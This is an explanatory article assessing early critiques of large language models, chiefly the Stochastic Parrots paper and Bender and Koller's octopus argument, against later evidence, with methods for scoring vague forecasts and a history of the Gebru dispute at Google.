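# Early Critiques of Large Language Models, Scored Against What Happened

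## The critiques of 2020–2021 and the models they described

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next or missing piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. In 2020 and 2021, when few people outside the field had used one, several linguists, computer scientists and cognitive scientists published warnings about them. They wrote that fluent text would mislead readers, that the models would pick up social prejudice and strengthen it, that training took too much energy, and that nobody could check the enormous collections of text used for it. The best-known warnings are in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a conference paper of March 2021, called the Parrots paper here. Its admirers now cite it as proof that the critics saw the trouble coming, and its detractors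 as proof that they misjudged the technology. The dispute depends partly on what the critics were describing, because the models of 2020 differed a good deal from those of 2026.

### What a language model was in autumn 2020

Bender and colleagues use "language model" for any system trained to predict strings. Such a system estimates how likely each possible token (a character, a word or a piece of a word) is to come next in a text or to fill a gap in it. The mathematician Claude Shannon proposed the idea in 1949, and in the early 1980s engineers began to build such models into speech recognisers and translation programs to help pick the most likely sentence from several candidates.

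Training consists of repeated guessing. The model receives a stretch of real text with the next token held back and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An algorithm then nudges the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so that the token which really came next would have got a higher probability. Multiplying these guesses together gives the probability of a whole passage:

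P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To write text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage and repeats the step. The word "stochastic", which means governed by chance, refers to these probabilities.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, which makes it good at interpreting text but poor at generating it. Developers mostly fine-tuned it, training it a little further on labelled examples, to classify text, for example by judging whether a review is favourable or whether a page answers a query. This appealed to them because it needed fewer labelled examples. Bender and colleagues cite ELMo, an earlier model of this family, which on one task needed 1% of the labelled data to match an older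 system trained on 10%.

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, generates text based only on what comes before, so it can continue any passage a user types. Users could often get it to summarise or answer questions by putting an instruction or a few examples in the prompt, without further training. In autumn 2020 OpenAI gave access only to people it had approved, so most of the public knew the model from excerpts others had posted.

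The Parrots paper contains a table of twelve recent models. Five of them give the range:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 340 million | 16 GB |
| T5-11B | Google | 11 billion | 745 GB |
| T-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| Switch-C | Google | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

From BERT to GPT-3, the number of parameters rose about 500-fold and the amount of training text about 36-fold. Bender and colleagues write that environmental impact and the difficulty of knowing what is in the data both grow with model size. But their own figures show that a developer could greatly enlarge a model without adding any text to document. Switch-C has over 140 times as many parameters as T5-11B and the same amount of training text.

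The table also shows how broadly the term "large language model" was used. The smallest entry, a slimmed-down BERT called DistilBERT, has 66 million parameters and was not suited to conversation. The critics' evidence about what LLMs do came partly from classifiers like BERT and partly from text generators like GPT-3.

### The critics and their claims

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, published *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) in July 2020. They defined meaning as a relation between a piece of language and something outside language, such as what the speaker intends, and concluded that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning. Because the argument rests on this definition, making the model larger does not affect it.

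Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, both of New York University, based their critique on GPT-3's output. In an August 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, they reported how the model had continued short stories about everyday situations. Some of the continuations were absurd, and Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had no grasp of the world its words were about. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague who had it ran their prompts. Their evidence covered only one model in the summer of 2020, and anyone with access to a later model could try the same prompts.

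The Parrots paper adopts Bender and Koller's view of meaning and adds much to it. Bender's joint first author, Timnit Gebru, was co-lead of Google's ethical AI team. The other two named authors were Angelina McMillan-Major, also of the University of Washington, and Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's colleague at Google, who signed with a pseudonym. The paper uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. It asks how big is too big for a language model, and recommends that researchers weigh environmental and financial costs first, collect only as much text as they can document, and look for directions other than ever larger models. Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides of a talk she gave to a Swedish audience, classes it as a survey and position paper with no new data or experiments. Any evidence in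 it therefore comes from other people's studies of the models available by 2020.

In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google's sister laboratory DeepMind, published the broadest list of risks, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They sorted 21 risks into six groups, including discrimination, misinformation, malicious use and environmental harm. They could draw on the Parrots paper, which was already famous.

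Bender recalls that the Parrots paper began as an exchange of private Twitter messages between her and Gebru. Four more Google researchers joined, and the pooled knowledge of seven co-authors made it possible to finish by the conference deadline of 7 October 2020. The co-authors revised the text after acceptance, and the final version, due on 22 January 2021, includes Switch-C, which Google had described only that month. It could not refer to later systems such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

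### The dispute at Google

In late November 2020 Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or remove its Google authors' names. By Bender's account, the paper had already passed the company's internal approval process, and the authors had sent it to more than thirty people for comment. Gebru wanted to know exactly what Google objected to and who was objecting. According to WIRED (2021), she titled her written reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". She then set conditions for staying, and on 2 December she said on Twitter that the company had forced her out.

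Google says Gebru resigned. In an email quoted in Screenshot Media's *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google*, the company told her that it could not agree to two of her conditions and that "we are accepting your resignation". Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, told staff that one condition was that Google identify everyone it had consulted in reviewing the paper. Gebru says she was fired. "I hadn't resigned", she wrote in a tweet reproduced in Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*; she had asked for conditions and said she would respond after her vacation. She had also asked to negotiate a last date of employment on her return, and Google closed her email account before she got back. Both sides agree that she set conditions and that Google refused them, but they disagree about whether that amounted to a resignation.

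Dean also objected to the paper itself, writing that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research, particularly recent work on making large models more energy efficient and reducing their bias. He added that Google had been given one day for internal review. Reporters who had obtained a draft counted 128 references. They wrote in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* that the paper did mention efforts to shrink models and measure bias, but described them as insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

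Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. The paper came out in March with four authors instead of seven, listing Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". The affair explains much of the paper's fame but has little bearing on its accuracy, except for Dean's complaint that the paper left out available remedies for energy use and bias. That complaint implies that the remedies would work, which has since been tested.

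### What developers added afterwards

The models people use in 2026 still begin as next-token predictors, but developers now do much more to them. In post-training, raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the LLM towards answers that score well. Developers also connected the models to web search and to programs that run code, so answers no longer have to come only from what the parameters retained. From late 2024 they trained models to write out long chains of working, rewarding them when the final answer passed an automatic check. They also built agents, in which a program calls the model in a loop, carries out the action it chooses and feeds back the result, sometimes for hours. "Trained on string prediction" therefore describes only the first stage of a current system, and an argument about what a model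 can learn from strings alone may not carry over to the rest. The critics had paid some attention to further training. In 2022 Bender pointed to work in which two OpenAI researchers, Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison, retrained GPT-3 on a small set of carefully chosen texts to change how it wrote about sensitive subjects, calling it a "partial proof of concept".

### The article of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 thdr, a user of the technology forum Hacker News, posted a link to a Tumblr article, *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true*. The post drew 79 comments within about three hours. The article's author seems to be Darren O'Connor, the name a commenter on the forum used. Latent Space (2026) listed the article on its AI news site with the summary "Every warning in the paper has now come true".

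The author counts five warnings. None of them is a quotation from the Parrots paper, and they match its sections only loosely:

| Warning as the 2026 article has it | Nearest matter in the Parrots paper |
|---|---|
| Ever larger models trained on ever larger scrapes of the internet would seem fluent and have no understanding of language | Section 5, on understanding and misdirected research; section 6, on readers who find meaning in synthetic text |
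| Models would absorb the bias of web text and amplify it | Section 4, on whose views the web contains; section 6, on the harm to readers and others |
| Environmental cost | Section 3, together with financial cost |
| Training datasets would be too large for anyone to audit | Section 4, under the name "documentation debt" |
| Power over language and culture would pass to the few companies able to pay for training | No section of its own; parts of sections 3 and 4 |

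"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" groups the risks differently, under four headings: environmental and financial costs, unmanageable training data, research trajectories, and the potential harms of synthetic language. MIT Technology Review found the same four in the draft. The article's list does not include research trajectories as a warning, although the paper gives a section to this worry that spending money and talent on ever larger models would divert them from work on machines that understand language.

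The fifth warning is the furthest from its source. According to the University of Washington's summary of the paper, Bender and colleagues wrote that the computing power required can shut out all but the best-resourced companies and research groups, and that those excluded include smaller developers outside the United States, Canada, Europe and China. They also wrote that web text over-represents dominant viewpoints. The article's author combines these two points into a prediction about control of culture, and adds that this was the warning Google cared about most. Google may have had private reasons, but the objections Dean put in writing concerned energy efficiency and bias. Google had an obvious interest in both, since BERT by then powered its search engine.

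The article also words the claims more firmly than the paper does. In the article, the models "would" amplify bias and the datasets "were" too large to audit. Bender and colleagues mostly wrote about risks. They argued that a field that collects ever larger datasets risks documentation debt, and that datasets that over-represent some views set models up to amplify them. A Hacker News reader warned others within hours that they were arguing with a summary and that the paper "isn't structured this way". Anyone who scores the article's five sentences is scoring firm predictions, most of which the paper presented as risks.

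## How to score a warning that was not written as a forecast

Grading the Parrots paper requires finding its testable claims about the years after March 2021. There are fewer than the paper's reputation suggests. Bender and colleagues spend much of the paper on results that other researchers had already published, and much of the rest is advice to their field. They also switch between firm and cautious wording within a paragraph, so it is easy to remember a "will" where they wrote "could".

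### Five kinds of statement

Bender and colleagues make statements of five kinds:

| Kind | Example from the Parrots paper | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Report of an existing finding | BERT associates phrases about people with disabilities with more negative words (a result of Hutchinson and colleagues) | A failed repeat of the experiment |
| Forecast | Language models that write text will "reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input" | Measurements of output less biased than the training text |
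| Warning | "we risk incurring documentation debt", meaning datasets that nobody documented and that are too large to document later | Very little, since a risk can be real and still come to nothing |
| Claim about concepts | "no actual language understanding is taking place" | A better account of what understanding is |
| Recommendation | Collect only as much text as the project has budgeted to document | Nothing; researchers can only follow it or ignore it |

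Only the forecasts and warnings in a paper are about the future. A report of an existing finding was already right or wrong when the paper came out. For instance, Bender and colleagues cite Gehman and colleagues, who had shown that models like GPT-3 can write toxic sentences after a harmless prompt. Researchers who found the same in later models were repeating that result, so counting it as a successful prediction would credit Bender and colleagues with what Gehman and colleagues had found.

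The claim about understanding rests partly on experiments and partly on an argument from the definition of meaning. In the experiments, researchers removed accidental cues from test questions and so exposed what the models had relied on. The results could be different with a newer model. The argument from definition, made by Bender and Koller, does not depend on any particular model, and Bender has since written that the parrot metaphor is not an empirical hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala, who collected and classified predictions about AI in 2012, used a similar category, "issues and metastatements", for claims of impossibility, such as the claim that nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of epistemology. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) analysed five well-known cases, including two from critics. These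 were Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the AI research of his day and John Searle's Chinese Room, the argument that a program could handle symbols correctly without understanding any of them.

Some passages combine a forecast with a warning. In their section on harms, Bender and colleagues write that a model trained on prejudiced text "will pick up" the associations in it. They then describe a risk that people spread the model's output, so that other readers meet the stereotypes and later models train on them. The first claim is a forecast, and the second is a warning because the harm follows only if people spread the text. A scorer has to grade the model's behaviour and the human consequences separately.

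### Three tests

A scorer can put each forecast and each warning to three tests.

Specificity is scored from 0 to 4, with one point for each detail the author states definitely: what will happen, who will do it or suffer it, how much, and by when. The warning about documentation debt gets 2 because it identifies what would go wrong and who would be responsible (anyone who collects ever larger datasets) but gives no amount or date. Most of the paper's warnings score no higher, because Bender and colleagues attach neither a date nor a numerical probability to anything they write about future language models.

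Falsifiability is graded yes, partly or no, according to whether any result observable by December 2026 would have counted against the statement. The bias forecast gets a yes, at least from anyone able to measure bias in both the training text and the output. Documentation debt gets a partly. A team that fully documented one of the giant datasets afterwards would have shown that it was not too large to document, but nobody could show that the field had never run the risk. Bender and colleagues also describe how McGuffie and Newhouse got GPT-3 to write like a conspiracy theorist, and they point out that such text could fill extremist recruitment boards. This warning gets a no, because it would still have been true if no extremist had ever tried it.

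Accuracy has four grades: borne out, partly borne out, not borne out and undecidable. "Partly borne out" is for a statement that held for some models or some people and failed for others. "Undecidable" is for cases where evidence is missing, where the wording fits opposite outcomes, or where a condition in the statement was never met. Unmet conditions matter especially for warnings, because developers may heed a warning and prevent the harm, and it would be wrong to mark the critic down for that.

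An accuracy grade means little without the other two grades. A warning that something "could" happen isn't wrong if it never happens, so a critic who writes only such warnings will have a perfect record. The credit a warning earns when it comes true depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome under the critic's view divided by its probability under the rival view.

### The Brier score, and why "may" defeats it

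Forecasters usually attach a probability to an event and later compare it with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For N yes-or-no questions it is:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

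Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give the example of a question about whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster who put the chance at 40% scores (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16, because Assad stayed. Had he fallen, the score would have been (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. (Brier's own version adds the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles both figures. Mellers and colleagues print both terms, but their totals include only one.)

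Forecasters do best under the Brier score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster thinks the chance is q and reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when p = q, so she gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. An American intelligence research agency used the Brier score to judge forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

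The formula needs a probability p and an outcome o, and "we risk" or "may" gives neither. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner give an example of the problem with p in the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015). In March 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had meant odds of about 65%, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much less. Kent then asked his colleagues how they had read it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The Soviet Union did not invade, so the same phrase scores 0.04, which is excellent, if read as 20%, and 0.64, which is much worse than guessing, if read as 80%.

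Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the American joint chiefs of staff told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance" of success, by which they meant roughly 30%. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked workshop participants to put a number on the phrase, they answered anywhere from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, according to *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*. Mellers and colleagues found that most people take "a good chance" of being assaulted to mean a higher probability than "a good chance" of rain. Readers may therefore take a warning about discrimination or disinformation to mean a higher probability than its author intended, simply because the outcome is bad.

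The missing o is an equal problem. Assad either held office on the last day of 2016 or did not, but no comparable fact settles whether the field is in documentation debt. Even with both inputs, scoring a single forecast shows little. Tetlock and Gardner recall a prediction market that gave a 75% chance that the Supreme Court would strike down President Obama's health care law. The court upheld it, and a *New York Times* journalist called the forecast wrong, although it had implied a 25% chance that the law would survive. Scores become informative when averaged over many questions, but the Parrots paper contains only a handful of forecasts.

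Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts from the tournament data to test a common objection from scholars who prefer words to numbers, that numerical forecasts imply more precision than anyone has. They rounded the forecasts to coarser steps and checked whether the Brier score got worse. In a related analysis that Mellers and colleagues describe, rounding the best forecasters' answers to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate, so their fine distinctions contained real information. However, the tournament questions had clear answers, and a claim about cultural harm often has none, even if its author attaches a number to it.

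### Forecasts from 2021 that could fail

People writing about AI at the time could make definite forecasts when they chose to. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates as late as 2050. A year later, Brooks (2019) graded his own predictions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* and planned to do so every year.

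The closest comparison with the Parrots paper is a set of forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021, five months after the paper was published. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that require a worked-out answer, not a multiple-choice selection. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. The forecasters gave probability distributions, and Hypermind typically pays by a scoring rule that, like Brier's, rewards honest probabilities.

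When the contest began, the best system got 6.9% of the MATH problems right, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the actual figure was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their distribution. Steinhardt had thought their MATH forecasts too bold when he first saw them. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, where they expected 57% and the best system reached about 68%. Progress was somewhat slower than they had forecast on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

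The MATH forecast for 2022 gets 4 out of 4 for specificity, a yes for falsifiability, and "not borne out" for accuracy. It was definite enough that Steinhardt could also look into why it failed. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which might have made them look more confident than they were. But he had also paid a separate group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without that limit, and the actual result of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of what they expected for 2026. Luck also played some part, because the developers of the winning system published their result on the day the question closed, and a one-day delay would have changed the outcome considerably.

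Steinhardt then registered his own forecast of the best MATH score for June 2023. The actual score was 69.6%, close to the middle of his distribution, as he reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. He also reviewed his written reasons and found that he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. A warning that something "may" happen can't be checked in this way.

Even definite forecasts can be inaccurate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of an AI progress tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Most of the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the site's combined forecasts only narrowly beat chance. People competing for prizes found these years hard to predict, so a few misses by the critics would not be surprising.

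### Observed and anticipated risks

Sorting risks into observed and anticipated is a practical compromise between giving each a full probability and saying only that it "may" happen. Weidinger and colleagues described the risks of language models as "established and anticipated" in their December 2021 report. The conference version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, June 2022), turned this distinction into labels. It calls a risk "observed" if there is already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if nobody has seen it yet but the authors consider it "sufficiently likely to merit attention". It gives evidence and possible remedies for each observed risk and treats the anticipated ones more briefly.

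About half the risks in their list are labeled as anticipated. These include fraud and scams, help with writing malicious software, users trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human, and the loss of income for creative workers. Cheating in exams was still labeled as anticipated in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. The labels make a later scorer's work much easier because they separate what was known from what was foreseen. In the Parrots paper, the reader has to sort the two sentence by sentence.

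The labels have limits. Weidinger and colleagues did not say how likely a risk must be to count as "sufficiently likely." They expected more of the anticipated risks to be observed over time, but did not estimate how many or when. A risk can also be labeled "observed" because of how a model behaved, without evidence that anyone was harmed. For the risk that false medical advice causes injury, part of the evidence was a trial in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and the chatbot agreed. No real patient received that answer. A scorer who upgrades a risk from anticipated to observed should state whether the evidence shows model behavior or harm to people.

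### How others have graded old predictions

Two projects have graded large numbers of loosely worded predictions after the fact. The first graded the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Stuart Armstrong broke them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers through two internet forums. Eighteen people signed up and nine submitted assessments, 531 in total. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order and graded them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

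Armstrong's instructions to assessors in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013) address most of the problems that come up in scoring critics of language models. A statement counted as a prediction only if someone in 1999 could have profited from believing it. Assessors had to decide what words like "routinely" would have meant to a reader at the time. Under the rule "No gain from ambiguity", they could not interpret a vague statement generously just because hindsight had made one meaning stand out. Armstrong's example was "Two mighty towers will fall", which looks like a prophecy after September 2001 but could have meant almost anything in 1999. But he gave Kurzweil two extra years, to 2011, because he suspected that Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format.

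*Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013) reported that volunteers graded 42% of Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, with the remainder undecidable. A second group of volunteers, on the website Youtopia, had almost the same instructions but chose which predictions to grade. They graded 30% true and 57% false. Kurzweil's own count was 102 correct out of 108, or 127 out of 147 in another version. The two groups differed by 12 percentage points in the share they graded true, which is a fair measure of how much such grades depend on the grader. The gap between either group and Kurzweil is several times larger.

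How finely a grader divides the text also affects the total. One volunteer complained that Armstrong had counted "intelligent roads are in use" and "local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional" as two predictions. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so a safe remark offset an ambitious miss. Armstrong had told assessors not to penalise triviality, and under his rules "Computers will get faster" counts as much as any other correct prediction.

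He repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019, again sending them out in random order (*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*). Thirty-four people returned grades. This time they judged 52% of the statements flatly false, and false or weakly false grades outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, according to Karnofsky (2022), *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

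Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the second project to learn how well thoughtful people predict the distant future. He worried about studying only people who had become famous for being right, so he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, who were famous for their stories. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade their non-fiction. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of everything the three had written outside fiction, and extracted every prediction it could find. It marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known at the time) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The difficulty rating fixes the weakness in Armstrong's rule about triviality.

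These are the figures for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The percentages leave out the ambiguous cases:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct | Share correct, difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

The difficulty ratings make Heinlein look far worse, because only one of his 17 difficult predictions with a clear result was correct. Asimov's 44% would have dropped to 35% if Arb had counted all his ambiguous predictions as misses, and risen to 56% if it had counted them all as hits. Karnofsky did not agree with every grade. Arb published its full data and offered $5 for every entry that it changed after a reader's objection. One reader objected to the "correct" grade for Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide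 radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft, and Arb agreed to change it to ambiguous.

The dispute at Google made the Parrots paper famous before anyone could know how its warnings would turn out, so hindsight affects the choice of this paper less than it would affect the choice of most old predictions. Hindsight can still affect which of its sentences get scored. The Tumblr article of June 2026 graded five paraphrases and found all five true, whereas Armstrong and Arb both started from the original wording. One person scoring the critics cannot supply nine volunteers, or a second group to check the first. But one person can write down the grades before looking at the evidence, accept "undecidable" as an answer, and explain how a reader in 2021 would have understood each vague word, so that others can dispute the interpretation as well as the verdict.

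## Whether language models understand, and the tasks they were said to fail

Bender and colleagues wrote in the Parrots paper that no understanding takes place inside a language model. They relied mainly on Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU*, published eight months earlier, which also describes tasks that a language model could not do. Those tasks are much easier to grade than the claim about understanding, because a model's answer to a sum can be checked, while people still disagree about what understanding is.

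### The argument from form and meaning

According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, a blog post and a reply to it led to a long Twitter argument in 2018 about whether a system could learn the meaning of language from text alone. Bender and Koller wrote their paper to set out their side, and it won best thematic paper at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

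Bender and Koller's argument rests on their definitions of form and meaning. Form is whatever anyone can observe of a language directly, such as marks on a page, the bytes in a text file or the sounds of speech. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things a speaker may want to get across. M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Bender and Koller say that intents concern something outside language. For example, a person who says "Open the window!" wants a listener to do something to a real window. Understanding an expression means working back from e to i.

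On their account, listeners can do this because they know more than the words. The conventional meaning of "It's cold in here" is the same in every conversation. To recognise the sentence as a request to close the window, a listener also has to know about the room and guess at the speaker's state of mind.

A pure language model, one trained only to predict text, receives expressions without the intents or situations that went with them. The expressions alone don't determine which intents they are paired with. Bender and Koller conclude that such a model "has a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it is trained on.

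They allowed one exception. If developers added data that tie text to something else, a model could conceivably learn the part of the meaning those data represent. One of their examples was Java code, some of which comes with unit tests, short checks that specify the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. A model trained on such tests would have "partial grounding". This exception matters a great deal for the models of 2026 because developers have trained them on this kind of data.

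### The octopus and the other examples

Bender and Koller illustrated the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and very good at finding statistical patterns, but it knows no English at first and cannot see either island. After listening for a long time, O can predict how B will reply to almost anything A writes. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

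How long the deception lasts depends on what A writes about. O copes well with small talk, because B has sent many similar messages before. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to and cannot try out the design, so it sends something B often said in similar exchanges, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because she reads meaning into it, as people readily do. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller wrote that O would fail here, because the task requires some inventiveness and the ability to connect words with real things.

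Bender and Koller gave two further examples, with more exact conditions, of questions they saw no way for a model to answer. In the first, a model trains on a huge collection of Java code with no record of what any program does when it runs, and a user then asks it for the output of a program. In the second, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a large collection of photographs with nothing linking them to the text. A user then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping.

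Bender and Koller also tried two prompts on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. One was a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear and carrying only sticks, and GPT-2's continuations were useless. The other was "Three plus five equals", which GPT-2 could not complete reliably. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

### How the examples fared

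The claim about the sum was false before Bender and Koller presented it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which OpenAI released in May 2020, two months before their conference, lists three-digit arithmetic among GPT-3's abilities in its abstract. With some worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. It had probably not memorised the answers, since OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3 was then a pure language model, trained only to predict text.

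The three-digit results are evidence about addition in general, at least for small numbers. They therefore count against Bender and Koller even if the two meant more than a single common sum, whose answer any model could pick up from its training text. Arithmetic can't be dismissed as mere form either, because Bender and Koller chose it as an example of a world outside language. So the critics who say that LLMs had already solved some of the prompts in 2020 are right about this one. Some of these critics attribute the prompts to the Parrots paper, which contains none of them.

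The bear example is harder to grade because Bender and Koller did not say what B ought to answer. In North America, people should generally play dead when a grizzly attacks and fight back against a black bear. A person who has never met a bear can learn this from a leaflet, and so can an LLM.

Bender and Koller wrote that a model's internal representations were "insufficient to e.g. correctly build a coconut catapult". In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, the blogger SE Gyges replies that LLMs trained only on text can explain how to build one, along with many things of similar complexity. Their lack of hands should not count against them. Gyges also cites an early version of GPT-4, reportedly trained only on text. In March 2023 Microsoft researchers asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested arranging the eggs in three rows of three on top of the book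 and laying the laptop on them to make a flat surface for the bottle.

This does not quite refute the story, because O has seen only the correspondence of two people, while an LLM has been trained on a large share of the web, including instructions for building catapults. Gyges proposes changing the story to reflect this, with a much cleverer creature that lives for a million years and reads every text message ever sent, and says it would apparently understand the language. That may be so, but the change shows that the original story is persuasive partly because O has so little text, whereas Bender and Koller meant their argument to hold for any amount.

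The Java and photograph examples remain untested under the conditions that Bender and Koller set, since developers had good reason to connect the two kinds of data. The closest experiment may be DeepMind's Flamingo of 2022. DeepMind's researchers took a language model trained on text alone, froze its parameters, and joined it through new connecting layers to an image-recognition network that had already learned to match pictures with text. They then trained only the connecting layers, on images together with text, and the combined system could answer questions about pictures. The language model evidently had knowledge useful for describing things it had never received as images. But the image network and the connecting layers had both learned from pictures paired with text, so Flamingo falls within the exception that Bender and Koller allowed.

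### Marcus and Davis's 157 tests

Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 directly, so their examples are better evidence about the models of 2020 than the octopus thought experiment. In MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they reported six failures, each from a different area of everyday reasoning. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw. When a lawyer's suit trousers were stained, GPT-3 had the lawyer decide to go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis also drew on Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis for a story about two girls buying a present, and GPT-3 lost track of who already owned a toy top.

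They attributed the errors to how GPT-3 learns. They suggested that the phrase about dying often follows phrases about being thirsty and unable to smell something, and that GPT-3 had joined them without considering whether grape juice is dangerous. In their view, it learned "correlations between words, and nothing more". GPT-2 had made the same kinds of mistakes, and they thought a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit".

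The article also linked to the complete record, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), which lists 157 tests. Marcus and Davis counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They rightly call these figures "essentially meaningless", because they had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game answered sensibly, without keeping a record. The 157 tests therefore show that a person could find failures, but not how common failures were.

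Marcus and Davis's colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt through GPT-3 twice, once at a setting that always returns the most probable continuation and once at a setting that adds randomness. The two runs often disagreed. In one prompt, a child's mother was in Barcelona at the time of the birth and the father was in Tokyo. The first run placed the birth in Barcelona and the second placed it in Tokyo. The grading could be strict. When GPT-3 had a diner without a spoon ask a neighbour to share one, Marcus and Davis marked it a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. Some successes were impressive. In one long story, GPT-3 correctly inferred from the sight of a Masonic lodge that a hiker had walked past a bridge.

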